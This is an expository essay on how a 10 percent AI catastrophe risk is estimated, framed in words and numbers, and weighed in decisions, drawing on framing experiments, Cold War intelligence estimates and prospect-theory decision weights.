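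A similar pair of urns can represent a 10 percent risk. The first contains 10 red balls and 90 white ones. For the second, someone tosses a coin to decide whether to put in 1 red ball or 19, then adds white balls to make 100. Drawing red means disaster. The chance of disaster from the second urn is ½ × 1% + ½ × 19% = 10%, the same as from the first. A person who has to draw once and cares only about expected value should not pay anything to switch urns. By this reasoning, a poorly grounded 10 percent should count for as much as a well-grounded one in a single choice.

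The urns do differ if people draw repeatedly. If someone draws one ball per decade for a century and puts it back each time, the chance of at least one red ball is 65 percent with the first urn but only 49 percent with the second, because there is an even chance that the second urn is nearly harmless. Someone who is this unsure about a risk of 10 percent per decade should therefore estimate a lower total risk for the century than someone who knows the risk exactly.

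A deeper objection to the calculation is that the standard theory of decisions with subjective probabilities may not apply to AI. Leonard Savage, who developed the theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply it where people cannot list the possible outcomes, as *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) recalls. But people still have to decide what to do about AI, and ambiguity aversion is not a reason to do nothing. A cautious regulator might act as if a risk between 1 and 19 percent were 19 percent. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that a regulator could equally use the lower figure to avoid unnecessary rules. The choice depends on whether the regulator fears the technology or the effects of regulating it more.

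### When learning more pays

Robustness matters a lot when people can learn more before they decide. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and a precaution would prevent it completely. The true risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 19 percent, and research could show which. If the precaution costs $80 billion, a government that does no research should buy it, because the expected loss without it is $100 billion.

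Research would lower the government's expected cost. Half the time, the government would learn that the risk is 1 percent, skip the precaution and accept an expected loss of $10 billion. The other half of the time, it would learn that the risk is 19 percent and spend the $80 billion. Its average cost would fall from $80 billion to $45 billion, so the research is worth up to $35 billion. The research would be worthless if the government already knew that the risk was exactly 10 percent.

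| Cost of the precaution | Best choice without research | Expected cost without research | Expected cost with research | Value of the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | Buy it | $5 billion | $5 billion | Nothing |
| $80 billion | Buy it | $80 billion | $45 billion | $35 billion |
| $120 billion | Skip it | $100 billion | $65 billion | $35 billion |
| $200 billion | Skip it | $100 billion | $100 billion | Nothing |

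Research has no value in the first and last rows because no result would change the decision. A $5 billion precaution is well worth its cost even at a 1 percent risk, so a government gains nothing by waiting for better estimates.

Real research is also less reliable. Suppose a study has an 80 percent chance of correctly identifying whether the risk is high or low. If it points to the low risk, the government should lower its estimate from 10 to 4.6 percent and skip the $80 billion precaution. A study this reliable is worth $17 billion. If the study is right only 60 percent of the time, a reassuring result lowers the estimate only to 8.2 percent. The government should then buy the precaution whatever the study finds, so the study is worth nothing.

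Delay can also cancel the benefit of doing research first. If more than about a third of the danger would come before the results, the government should buy the $80 billion precaution immediately, even if the research is free and perfectly accurate. A poorly grounded 10 percent is therefore a good reason to do quick, informative research before taking an expensive and irreversible step, but not to wait for certainty.

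### The distribution behind the estimate

In 2022 the Future Fund, a foundation that supported work on existential risk, offered prizes for essays that changed its views about AI. A health economist entered an essay that applied the idea of uncertain probabilities to AI risk as a whole. The economist divided the path to catastrophe into six steps, adapted from Joe Carlsmith's model, and asked 42 people interested in AI risk how likely each step was if the earlier ones happened. Multiplying the typical answers gave a risk of 18.7 percent.

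The economist then chose one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3 percent, and about one in 20 was 50 percent or higher. Low results were common because one low answer is enough to make the product low. For example, if four answers are 60 percent and one is 10 percent, the product is only 1.3 percent even when the sixth is 100 percent.

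The essay concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, but might live in one where it is very high. A foundation should therefore plan for each case instead of for a middling risk. If the risk is high, people might give up much of the economic benefit of AI to avoid disaster. If it is low, they might treat AI as they treat natural pandemics, with modest preparation and a massive response if something goes wrong. The essay recommended spending much more on finding out which case we are in, especially by studying whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power.

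Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum criticized the calculation. The essay's headline risk of 1.6 percent was a geometric mean of the odds, which gives very small probabilities more influence than an ordinary average does. The ordinary average of the same 5,000 results was 9.65 percent. For the urn with 1 or 19 red balls, the geometric mean of the odds would give 4.6 percent, although the chance of drawing red is 10 percent. The economist replied that the distribution mattered more than either average.

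Mixing different people's answers caused another problem. Suppose an optimist gives every step 10 percent and a pessimist gives every step 99 percent. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94 percent, which average 47 percent. If we choose between their answers separately at each step, the average falls below 3 percent, because this assumes that someone who is wrong about one step is no less trustworthy about the next. When the economist multiplied each respondent's own answers, the ordinary average rose from about 9.6 to 17.3 percent. The economist agreed that this problem was the strongest objection to the essay.

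Other critics thought that dividing catastrophe into six steps that must all happen makes it look unlikely from the start. Someone who has no idea and answers 50 percent to all six questions gets a risk of 1.6 percent. If the questions were about six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, the same person would get a risk of 98.4 percent. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) raises the further difficulty for such models that people may not know all the possible outcomes or what their own options involve.

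A last criticism is that the survey provides little evidence for the essay's advice to prepare two plans. That advice is good if researchers can tell whether alignment is easy or hard before the expensive decisions, but disagreement among respondents does not show how much of the uncertainty anyone could resolve in time. One respondent might be certain that a coin toss in 2040 will decide our fate. Another might think alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 99 percent chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1 percent chance. Both would put the risk at 50 percent, but research now could reduce only the second respondent's uncertainty.

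### Numbers without beliefs

Some people who answer 10 percent in a survey may not believe the risk is 10 percent. A user on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why AI researchers seemed so calm when 48 percent of those surveyed in 2022 had given at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. One commenter replied that most researchers probably have no stable belief that such a number could describe. In the commenter's view, they will give a probability if asked, but many distrust abstract arguments without direct evidence and may never seriously consider that extinction could happen.

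The large effect of question format on the college graduates' answers fits this explanation, though AI researchers may have firmer views. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Those experts may never have considered the arguments, or people who were already worried may have read more about AI safety. Asking the same researchers again after a few months, in a different format, would better test how firm their views are. The steady medians in Grace's surveys do not establish that individual views are firm, because researchers' answers can change a lot while the median stays the same.

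If the commenter is right, these researchers are not knowingly accepting a one in ten chance of killing everyone, and reminding them of their own answers will probably not persuade them to act. The commenter suggested instead giving them arguments based on evidence from existing AI systems. Surveying thousands more researchers would not make the estimate much more reliable, because averaging can cancel out random errors but does not add evidence the respondents lacked.

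## How numbers and words frame the same risk

A surgeon can say that 90 of every 100 patients survive an operation, or that 10 of every 100 die. Similarly, someone describing the risk from AI can say there is a 90 percent chance that things go well, or a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The best-known experiment on this kind of framing used the same 90 and 10 percent figures.

### Ninety survivors or ten deaths

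McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read how many of 100 people would be alive at each stage, and others read how many would be dead.

| Of 100 people | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
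|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) describes a study in which people chose between surgery and radiation. Out of every 100 patients, surgery killed 10 almost immediately but left 12 more alive after five years than radiation did. Of the 247 people who read the outcomes as survival figures, 18 percent chose radiation, compared with 44 percent of the 336 who read them as mortality figures. Tversky and Kahneman thought that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10 percent to zero feels like a bigger improvement than raising the survival rate from 90 to 100 percent. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians or business students who knew statistics than among patients.

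Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, quote results from the same study that imply 25 and 42 percent. The two pairs of figures probably average over different groups, because the 1982 researchers also varied whether they named the treatments and whether they gave life expectancies. In both pairs, most people accepted the operation under either wording. The wording changed the choice of about one person in four in the first pair and one in six in the second.

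Macchi and Zulato suspected that many readers had misunderstood the mortality figures. The 32 deaths after one year include the 10 during surgery, and the 66 after five years include all the earlier ones. But people normally expect to learn something new from each number, and someone who adds up all three gets 108 deaths among 100 patients. One student did this, noticed that the total was more than 100, and still chose radiation.

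With the original wording, Macchi and Zulato found an even larger shift than in 1982. Among 150 students, 81 percent of those who read the survival figures chose surgery, compared with 20 percent of those who read the mortality figures. They then reworded the mortality version for new participants to say that 10 people die during surgery, "22 more" within a year and "34 more" within five years. The effect practically vanished, with 73 percent choosing surgery after reading the survival figures and 71 percent after reading the mortality figures. In a last study, about half of the people who read the original mortality figures said the numbers were wrong, compared with about one in nine of those who read clearer versions.

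Much of the famous shift may therefore come from bad arithmetic rather than the contrast between 90 and 10. But the rewritten test had only 45 people in each group, so it could have missed a real shift of 15 or 20 points. *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2013) asked a similar question about a relative with cancer, avoided the adding problem, and still found an effect. On a scale from 1 (certainly radiation) to 6 (certainly surgery), the students' average answer was 3.22 with survival figures and 2.68 with mortality figures.

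Nobody can make this mistake with a 10 percent risk from AI, because there is only one number. Peng and colleagues asked another question that is closer to the AI case. Students who read that 70 of 100 patients got better on a drug rated its effect at 4.36 out of 6 on average, while those who read that 30 of 100 did not get better rated it at 3.26.

### Three kinds of framing

People often explain the surgery result with a more famous experiment, Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 "Asian disease" problem. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One group chooses between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. Another group chooses between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody dies. Both groups face the same options, but about three-quarters of the first group choose the certain outcome and about three-quarters of the second choose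 the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people usually avoid risks when they think about gains and accept them when they think about losses.

This shift is the opposite of the one in the surgery problem. Describing outcomes in terms of survivors made people more cautious about the disease but more willing to undergo a dangerous operation. Describing them in terms of deaths therefore does not always make people prefer the safer option.

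In 1998 the psychologists Irwin Levin, Sandra Schneider and Gary Gaeth sorted framing effects into three types. The AI examples in this table are new.

| Type | What the wording changes | An example about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute framing | Whether a description of one thing names its good or its bad side | "AI has a 90 percent chance of going well" or "a 10 percent chance of going catastrophically" |
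| Risky-choice framing | Whether the outcomes of a safe and a risky option look like gains or losses | "A pause keeps the wealth we have" or "a pause costs us the growth we would have had" |
| Goal framing | Whether a message stresses the benefit of acting or the harm of not acting | "Safety research will protect your children" or "without safety research, your children will be in danger" |

The surgery problem is hard to classify in this scheme. Sher and McKenzie cite it in *Framing Effects and Rationality* as evidence about attribute framing, because each treatment's survival rate can also be stated as a death rate. Peng and colleagues treat it as a risky choice between options that are not equally good. Both programs in the disease problem save 200 people on average, but a patient in the surgery problem may have good reasons to prefer one treatment.

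The types of framing lead to different predictions about AI. If people judge the technology by a single description, as in attribute framing, "a 10 percent chance of catastrophe" should make it look worse and increase support for prevention. But voters who are asked for a large safety budget may see the money as a certain loss and the catastrophe as only a possible one. They may then prefer to gamble that the catastrophe won't happen, as people do when they hear about 400 certain deaths. An advocate who stresses both the danger and the cost of prevention in the same speech could make voters less willing to pay.

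This second prediction is uncertain at a 10 percent risk. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people often stop gambling on losses when the chance of losing is small. However, *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports that a meta-analysis pooling the results of framing experiments did not find the expected reversal at low probabilities.

### How large the effects are

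Kühberger's review reports the size of framing effects as the difference between two groups divided by the spread of answers within them. Values near 0.5 count as medium. His 1998 meta-analysis of about 30,000 participants found an average of 0.31. A 2018 update that corrected for unpublished results found 0.52, and a multi-laboratory replication of the disease problem found 0.60. In experiments like the disease problem, 63 percent of people choose the certain option when the wording is about lives saved, compared with 41 percent when it is about deaths.

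The effect of risky-choice framing is well established, but goal framing has little effect. Meta-analyses of persuasive messages estimate the effect of goal framing at about 0.1 or find no consistent effect. An organization that rewrites its appeal to stress the harms of not funding safety, instead of the benefits of funding it, is unlikely to receive many more donations.

There is less evidence about attribute framing, the type closest to "90 percent fine" and "10 percent catastrophe". Kühberger knew of no meta-analysis that covered it as a whole. One analysis of 25 studies about food found that positive wording greatly improved people's attitudes (effect size 0.82) but barely changed what they intended to do (0.05). If the same is true of AI, a frightening description might change answers in opinion polls much more than support for a particular budget.

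Medical studies give another reason to doubt that wording has large effects on real decisions. Gigerenzer (2015), in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, cites a review of 40 framing studies, most of them about hypothetical choices. People agreed to surgery more readily when they read survival rates rather than death rates. But the reviewers found no such effect on consent to medication or immunization, or in studies of real decisions. Patients deciding about an actual operation can ask questions, as can officials setting a budget, while people who read a headline about AI usually form an opinion without asking any.

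### When the choice of frame is evidence

Tversky and Kahneman considered framing effects irrational because they violate invariance, the principle that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference." They regarded this principle as so basic that it is usually an unstated assumption in theories of choice. If 90 survivors and 10 deaths in 100 are the same fact, it seems a rational patient should respond to both the same way.

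Sher and McKenzie found a gap in this argument. A patient learns the fact from a doctor who chose one of several ways to state it. If doctors tend to choose different words in different situations, the patient can learn more from the wording than from the number alone.

In one experiment, participants had a full glass of water and an empty one. They poured half the water into the empty glass, and the experimenters then asked for either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Although both glasses fitted either description, people handed over the glass that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty cup. They took "half-empty" to refer to what the glass used to contain, and most did not realize that the experiment was about wording.

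People tend to mention whatever is more frequent than they expected. Sher and McKenzie asked people to roll a die six times and describe the result. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, and others had five black sides and one white. When black and white each came up three times, 83 percent of the people whose die had one black side reported how often black had come up, compared with 36 percent of those whose die had five. Three black results are a lot for a die with one black side.

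Gigerenzer gives the example of a patient considering heart surgery with a 90 percent chance of being alive five years later. The patient cannot decide from this number alone, because it does not show how many people survive without surgery. In an experiment he describes, 80 to 94 percent of participants chose to describe an operation by its survival rate when fewer patients survived without it, but a smaller share did so when more patients survived without it. A patient who hears "90 percent survive" can therefore reasonably suspect that the doctor thinks surgery helps.

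Gigerenzer uses this evidence against people who want governments to steer citizens' choices because citizens are supposedly irrational. He argues that responding to a doctor's choice of words takes social intelligence, and that reading between the lines is harder than applying a rule of logic. This is a good defense of a patient who trusts the doctor and has no other information, but it is weaker if the doctor chose the words to get the patient's consent. In interviews for *Ethical Management of Elective Surgery Waiting Lists*, clinicians recognized that patients prefer a 90 percent chance of avoiding complications to a "10 per cent risk" of having them. A surgeon who knows this can use the survival rate to recommend an operation the patient would do better to refuse.

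### Shifts that information does not explain

Sher and McKenzie thought the information conveyed by a frame justified the direction of the shifts in attribute framing, but not necessarily their size, and they did not claim that it explains every framing effect. For the disease problem, they had only preliminary evidence. They gave people complete descriptions of both programs, asked which one they preferred, and then had them explain the options to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81 percent described that option by the lives it would save, compared with 48 percent of those who preferred the gamble. A speaker's wording was therefore some evidence of their preference, though Sher and McKenzie did not know how much of the usual framing effect this could explain.

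Gigerenzer pointed out that the sure option is usually worded as "200 people will be saved," which omits the 400 who will die, and that listeners may take this wording as a recommendation. He cited several studies in which the framing effect disappeared when the description was complete.

DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested this with 1,697 American adults. With the usual incomplete descriptions, 23.8 percent of choices were for the gamble when the wording was about gains and 47.5 percent when it was about losses. With complete descriptions, the figures were 25.0 and 34.9 percent. Completing the descriptions removed more than half of the effect but left a difference of about ten percentage points. Most of the earlier studies used fewer than 100 people for this comparison and could easily have missed a difference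 of that size.

DeKay explains the rest by arguing that people find "400 people will not be saved" less extreme than "no people will be saved". Even with a complete description, the certain option therefore looks slightly good when the wording is about saving people and slightly bad when it is about deaths. A defender of Gigerenzer could reply that a speaker who talks about saving people sounds more hopeful than one who talks about death, even when both give all the numbers. DeKay's experiment cannot rule this out.

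A different experiment by Tversky and Kahneman is harder to defend as social intelligence. They asked 150 people to make two choices at the same time:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000;
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000.

Most people took the sure gain, most gambled on the loss, and 73 percent did both. That combination gives a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. Only 3 percent chose the opposite combination, which gives a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750. It is $10 better whether they win or lose. When Tversky and Kahneman showed people the combined results, everyone chose the better combination.

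The worse combination would not be a sensible choice, whatever the speaker hinted. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern with smaller amounts of real money, which counts against Gigerenzer's remark that a review of hundreds of framing studies found none in which framing actually harmed people's health or wealth. A government can make a similar mistake if it treats one program as a gain to secure and another as a loss to avoid, and never compares their combined effects on the risk.

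### What "90 percent fine" tells a listener

A listener can learn something about a speaker from whether they say "90 percent fine" or "10 percent catastrophe". Suppose everyone who discusses AI risk puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent, but half believe the public underestimates it and half believe the public overestimates it. Of those who think the public underestimates the risk, 80 percent say "10 percent catastrophe" and 20 percent say "90 percent fine". Of those who think the public overestimates it, 30 percent say "10 percent catastrophe" and 70 percent say "90 percent fine".

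A listener who hears "10 percent catastrophe" should then be 73 percent sure that the speaker thinks the public is too relaxed (0.40 ÷ 0.55). The figure falls to 22 percent if the speaker says "90 percent fine" (0.10 ÷ 0.45). These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning works whenever the two groups of speakers differ in how often they use each phrase.

In 2020, a reader of Rohin Shah's newsletter drew an inference of this kind from its title. The reader correctly worked out what Shah thought of other people's estimates but still disagreed with him about what to do.

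It is less clear which phrase people would normally use for a 10 percent risk. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* (2021) reports that speakers tend to mention the larger part of a whole, and the part that has grown. By this rule, "90 percent fine" is the ordinary description and reveals little, while "10 percent catastrophe" suggests that the speaker thinks the risk has risen or is higher than people assume. But Sher and McKenzie argue that people also mention whatever is most notable, and the end of civilization is highly notable. If people usually describe disasters by the chance that they happen, "90 percent fine" reveals more, because it suggests that the speaker is trying to reassure someone.

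A speaker's choice of frame should not change the listener's estimate of the risk very much, because the speaker has already stated the number. The frame is mainly evidence of what the speaker thinks of other people's estimates, or wants them to do. That evidence can matter to a listener who knows little and trusts the speaker. If Geoffrey Hinton stresses the 10 percent, he may know something about the prospects for prevention that the number leaves out. But he has also said publicly that governments should act, and a listener who knows this learns almost nothing more from his wording.

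The frame should not affect a decision if the speaker did not choose it for a relevant reason. For example, an editor may have shortened a headline, or a press office may have tested which version gets more clicks. In psychology experiments, researchers assign each participant a version at random, but participants usually don't know this, so a difference between their answers is weak evidence that they are irrational. The evidence would be much stronger if participants knew the versions had been assigned at random and those who read "10 percent catastrophe" still wanted to spend more.

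Even a reasonable response to framing can cause trouble when different audiences hear different versions. For example, an AI company might tell investors about a 90 percent chance of success and tell regulators about a 10 percent chance of disaster. Investors may infer that the company considers the danger minor, while regulators infer that it wants strict rules. Both groups may be wrong about what the company thinks, even though the numbers they heard were true.

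### Words that point toward yes or no

Many people describe risks in words instead of numbers. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun found in the 1990s that these words convey how likely an event is and also direct attention to one of the two outcomes. Phrases such as "a chance", "possible" and "some probability" focus people on the event happening, while "doubtful", "uncertain" and "unlikely" focus them on it not happening.

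One way to find the direction of a phrase is to ask people to complete a sentence that contains it. People usually complete "There is a chance that the treatment will work, because…" with a reason it might work, such as a skilled doctor, and "It is doubtful that the treatment will work, because…" with a reason it might fail. A speaker can use either phrase for the same probability, but the listener thinks about different evidence depending on the phrase.

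Teigen and Brun showed in 1999 that the words used to describe a probability can affect the advice people give. They asked people whether a friend with migraines should try a long and expensive new treatment. Some read that doctors saw "some possibility" that it would help, and others read that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would. People took both phrases to mean a chance of roughly 30 percent. Yet about nine in ten of those who read "some possibility" recommended the treatment, compared with about a third of those who read "quite uncertain".

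The information these phrases convey may also explain part of this difference. Doctors who say "some possibility" probably want the friend to consider the treatment, and people who ask for advice have good reason to notice. But the experiment shows why people who agree on a number may not agree on what to do. If one official reads that there is "some possibility" of an AI catastrophe and another reads that a catastrophe is "quite uncertain", they might translate both phrases into the same percentage and still give their minister opposite advice.

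Whether a phrase sounds reassuring also depends on which event the speaker names. "It is doubtful that AI will destroy us" and "it is doubtful that we will survive AI" both express doubt, but only the first is reassuring. When Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", the word "possibility" suggested that it might happen, while "remote" suggested that it could be ignored.

Adding a word or phrase to a percentage can make the same risk sound smaller or larger. "Only 10 percent" implies that the listener expected more or that the risk is small enough to accept, while "as much as 10 percent" implies that the listener expected less or should be alarmed. Teigen and Brun pointed out that even a bare number can express either a possibility or a doubt, depending on the context. After a discussion of why AI might go wrong, 10 percent sounds like a conclusion that it could, but after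 a list of reasons for optimism, it sounds like a small remaining doubt.

Both phrases can mislead people who do not share the speaker's reference point. Worried longtermists would have understood Shah if he had told them the risk was "only 10 percent", but if a newspaper had repeated the phrase, readers who had never thought about AI risk would probably have taken it as a reason not to worry.

"As much as" can also mean "up to". A reader who sees "as much as 10 percent" may think that 10 percent is the top of a range and that the best estimate is lower. The writer may have meant that the best estimate is 10 percent and that this is surprisingly high. A writer can avoid the confusion by expressing surprise in a separate sentence.

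### "A fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

Vague words are most dangerous when the writer and the decision-maker take them to mean different probabilities. In early February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles near the town of Trinidad and overthrow Fidel Castro. They reported that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". David Gray, the general who led the review, later told the journalist Peter Wyden that his team had put the chance at about 30 percent. Some accounts give the odds as three to one against, or 25 percent. The report that reached President Kennedy contained neither figure.

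Gray said that he and his colleagues had expected readers to understand "a fair chance" as not too good. But "fair" can also mean reasonable. Even a reader who guessed the right number could have misjudged the plan, because "a chance of success" leads people to think of ways the plan might work. "The plan will probably fail" would have conveyed the same estimate and made the president ask why it would fail.

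The Joint Chiefs' "fair chance" referred to a landing at Trinidad that never took place. Kennedy thought that site too conspicuous, so the CIA moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs. In March the Chiefs judged this the best of the new options but less likely to succeed than the original plan, so their estimate for the actual invasion should have been lower. Cuban forces defeated the invasion within three days. Kennedy had other reasons to go ahead, including confident advice from the CIA and the problem of what to do with a trained force of exiles. A clear "30 percent" might not have stopped him, but it would have made the Chiefs' doubts much harder to overlook.

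### "A serious possibility" in Yugoslavia

Sherman Kent, who later headed the CIA's Office of National Estimates, described a similar misunderstanding from 1951. He and his colleagues had written that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds they meant. Kent said he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the official, whose own colleagues had also taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

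Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the estimate, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. They had all agreed on the sentence without noticing that they disagreed about the risk, because each could read their own view into it. The attack never came, but that does not show who was right, because an event with a 65 percent chance fails to happen about a third of the time.

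The word "serious" made the phrase "serious possibility" especially unclear. It can mean that the attack is fairly likely, or that it would have grave consequences however likely it is. A 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe is a serious possibility because of its consequences, but someone who takes "serious" to mean "fairly likely" may conclude that the speaker believes the risk is 50 percent or more and dismiss the speaker as an alarmist.

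Later research suggests that this confusion is common. Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison (2022), in *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?*, asked 250 people, 50 for each of five languages, to match phrases to pictures of 100 tiles, in which the number of orange tiles showed the chance of winning a prize. People used similar words for chances above 80 percent but varied more for middling and low ones. For a 40 percent chance, Arabic speakers used 15 of the 18 available phrases and Mandarin speakers used 7.

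In the same study, native speakers translated "likely" as "possible" in the French version and "möglich" in the German version, words that many speakers would also use for something quite improbable. An international statement that an AI catastrophe is "possible" or "likely" may therefore make different claims in different languages. The study was about winning a prize, so it cannot show whether people would use the same words for a disaster.

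In an essay published in 1964, Kent proposed a table that gave each probability phrase a fixed range. "Probable" would mean 75 percent, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" would mean 93 percent, give or take about 6. "Almost certainly not" would mean 7 percent, give or take about 5, a range that includes 10 percent. An analyst who followed the table would therefore have to write that a catastrophe with a 10 percent chance will almost certainly not happen. Readers who knew the table would understand the number, but the sentence would still sound like permission to ignore the risk. Isidor Rabi's objection to the word "remote" also applies here.

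## How people weigh a 10 percent chance and set priorities

People who understand what "10 percent" means can still give it different weight in their decisions. In an expected-value calculation, a 10 percent chance of losing $50 is equivalent to a certain loss of $5. In experiments, many people act as if such a chance were considerably larger, while others ignore small chances.

### Giving 10 percent extra weight

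Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory describes how people choose between gambles. It replaces each probability with a decision weight, which measures how much the probability influences the choice. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated these weights from the choices of 25 people. The median person would accept a certain loss of $8 to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing $50, and a certain loss of $14 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $400, although the expected losses were only $5 and $4. But the median person would accept a certain loss of only $39 to avoid a 90 percent chance of losing $50, which is less than the expected loss of $45.

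For losses, they summarized the pattern with this formula:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^δ ÷ (*p*^δ + (1 − *p*)^δ)^(1/δ)

Here *p* is the probability, *w*(*p*) is its decision weight, and δ measures how far a person's decision weights depart from the stated probabilities. If δ is 1, the weight equals the probability. The median δ was 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains.

For a 10 percent chance of loss, 0.1^0.69 is about 0.204 and 0.9^0.69 is about 0.930. Their sum is 1.134, and raising it to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.200. The decision weight is therefore 0.204 ÷ 1.200, or about 0.17. A typical person in the experiment gave a 10 percent chance of loss about the same weight that a 17 percent chance would have in an expected-value calculation.

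| Probability of loss | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision weight | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

Three of the 25 people differed from the typical person and usually preferred to gamble when the chance of a loss was 10 percent or less. The losses were also small and hypothetical. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment in Beijing with students who could earn about three times their normal monthly income and who still valued a 5 percent chance of winning at three times its expected value. But that experiment involved prizes rather than losses, and no experiment can put civilization at stake.

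The extra weight has a limited effect on budgets because most AI safety projects offer only a small reduction in risk. By the formula, lowering a risk from 10 to 9 percent reduces its decision weight from 0.170 to 0.160, so a typical person would value that reduction almost correctly. They would overvalue a project that removed the whole 10 percent, because the decision weight would fall by 0.17 rather than 0.10, but few AI safety projects can promise that.

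The formula also implies that people value equal reductions in risk differently. Lowering a risk from 50 to 45 percent reduces its decision weight by about 0.03, compared with 0.06 for 10 to 5 percent and 0.11 for 5 percent to zero. Complete elimination seems especially attractive, even when it covers only part of the overall risk. In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) told one group of students about a disease that would strike 20 percent of the population and a vaccine that protected half the people who took it. Another group read about two strains that would each strike 10 percent, and a vaccine that fully protected against only one of them. Both vaccines cut the overall risk from 20 to 10 percent, but 40 percent of the first group said they would take theirs, compared with 57 percent of the second.

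### Treating a small chance as zero

Other experiments suggest that people ignore some risks entirely. Paul Slovic and his colleagues ran insurance games for *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977). Players drew from imaginary urns and lost points if the ball was blue, unless they had bought insurance for one point. In one urn, 1 ball in 1,000 was blue, and drawing it meant losing 1,000 points. In another, 100 in 1,000 were blue, and drawing one meant losing 10 points. The expected loss was one point for every urn, so insurance was equally good value for each.

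Players bought more insurance against the small, likely losses than against the large, unlikely ones. One possible explanation is that people refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability falls below some threshold. Another is that each additional point lost hurts less than the one before, so losing 1,000 points does not feel a hundred times worse than losing 10.

Homeowners behaved similarly. Few people in flood-prone areas bought flood insurance, even though the US government sold it at heavily subsidized rates. Slovic and colleagues report that most of the homeowners interviewed did not expect the government to rescue them after a disaster, and most seemed never to have considered how they would recover. The researchers suggest that people have "a finite reservoir of concern" and could not live productively if they worried about every unlikely threat. Kunreuther and Pauly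 (2001) add in *Ignoring Disaster* that learning about a risk and its insurance takes effort, so it can be sensible to ignore both.

Slovic and his colleagues also found that people think of insurance as an investment and regard a payment after a loss as the return. Spending to reduce existential risk looks like a bad investment from this point of view, because if it works, the catastrophe doesn't happen and the people who paid get no visible return.

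The laboratory evidence for a threshold is less solid than the flood surveys suggest. In *To Insure or not to Insure?*, Theil gave 118 students in Vienna a similar set of choices, but stated losses in money and probabilities as the average number of losses per thousand. About 60 percent wanted insurance against a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100,000 units, compared with 37 percent who wanted it against a 10 percent chance of losing 1,000. The earlier game with urns and points had produced the opposite result, which Theil attributed to the game's design. His own result is also hard to reconcile with prospect theory. The premium equaled the expected loss, so anyone who gave a 10 percent chance a weight of 0.17 should have bought the insurance, but most of the students didn't want it.

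McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, used real money and found a clearer division. People bid for insurance against a 1 to 90 percent chance of losing $4. When the chance was 1 percent, some bid nothing and others bid much more than the expected loss. The split persisted through 50 rounds of a second experiment, in which the possible loss was $40. McClelland and colleagues compared this with how people outside the laboratory seem either to dismiss unlikely hazards or to worry about them too much.

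An average can hide such a split. If half of a group bids nothing and the other half bids twice the expected loss, the average bid equals the expected loss even though nobody bid that amount.

At higher probabilities, the average bids were close to expected value, so there is little evidence that people treat a plain 10 percent chance as zero. But a 10 percent risk over a century is only about 0.1 percent a year, and someone who thinks one year at a time may never consider the 10 percent figure. Slovic and his colleagues make this argument about seat belts. A car trip had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disabling injury, which is easy to ignore, but over 50 years of driving the chance was about one in three. People asked to consider a lifetime of driving viewed seat belts more favorably than people who considered one trip at a time.

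Uncertainty about the odds may also reduce the number of people who ignore a risk. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an insurance experiment with large amounts of money and very small probabilities of loss. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probability was ambiguous rather than exact, fewer people refused to pay, and the rest offered more. If the same is true of AI, admitting that a 10 percent estimate is shaky could increase support for prevention.

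### Description and experience

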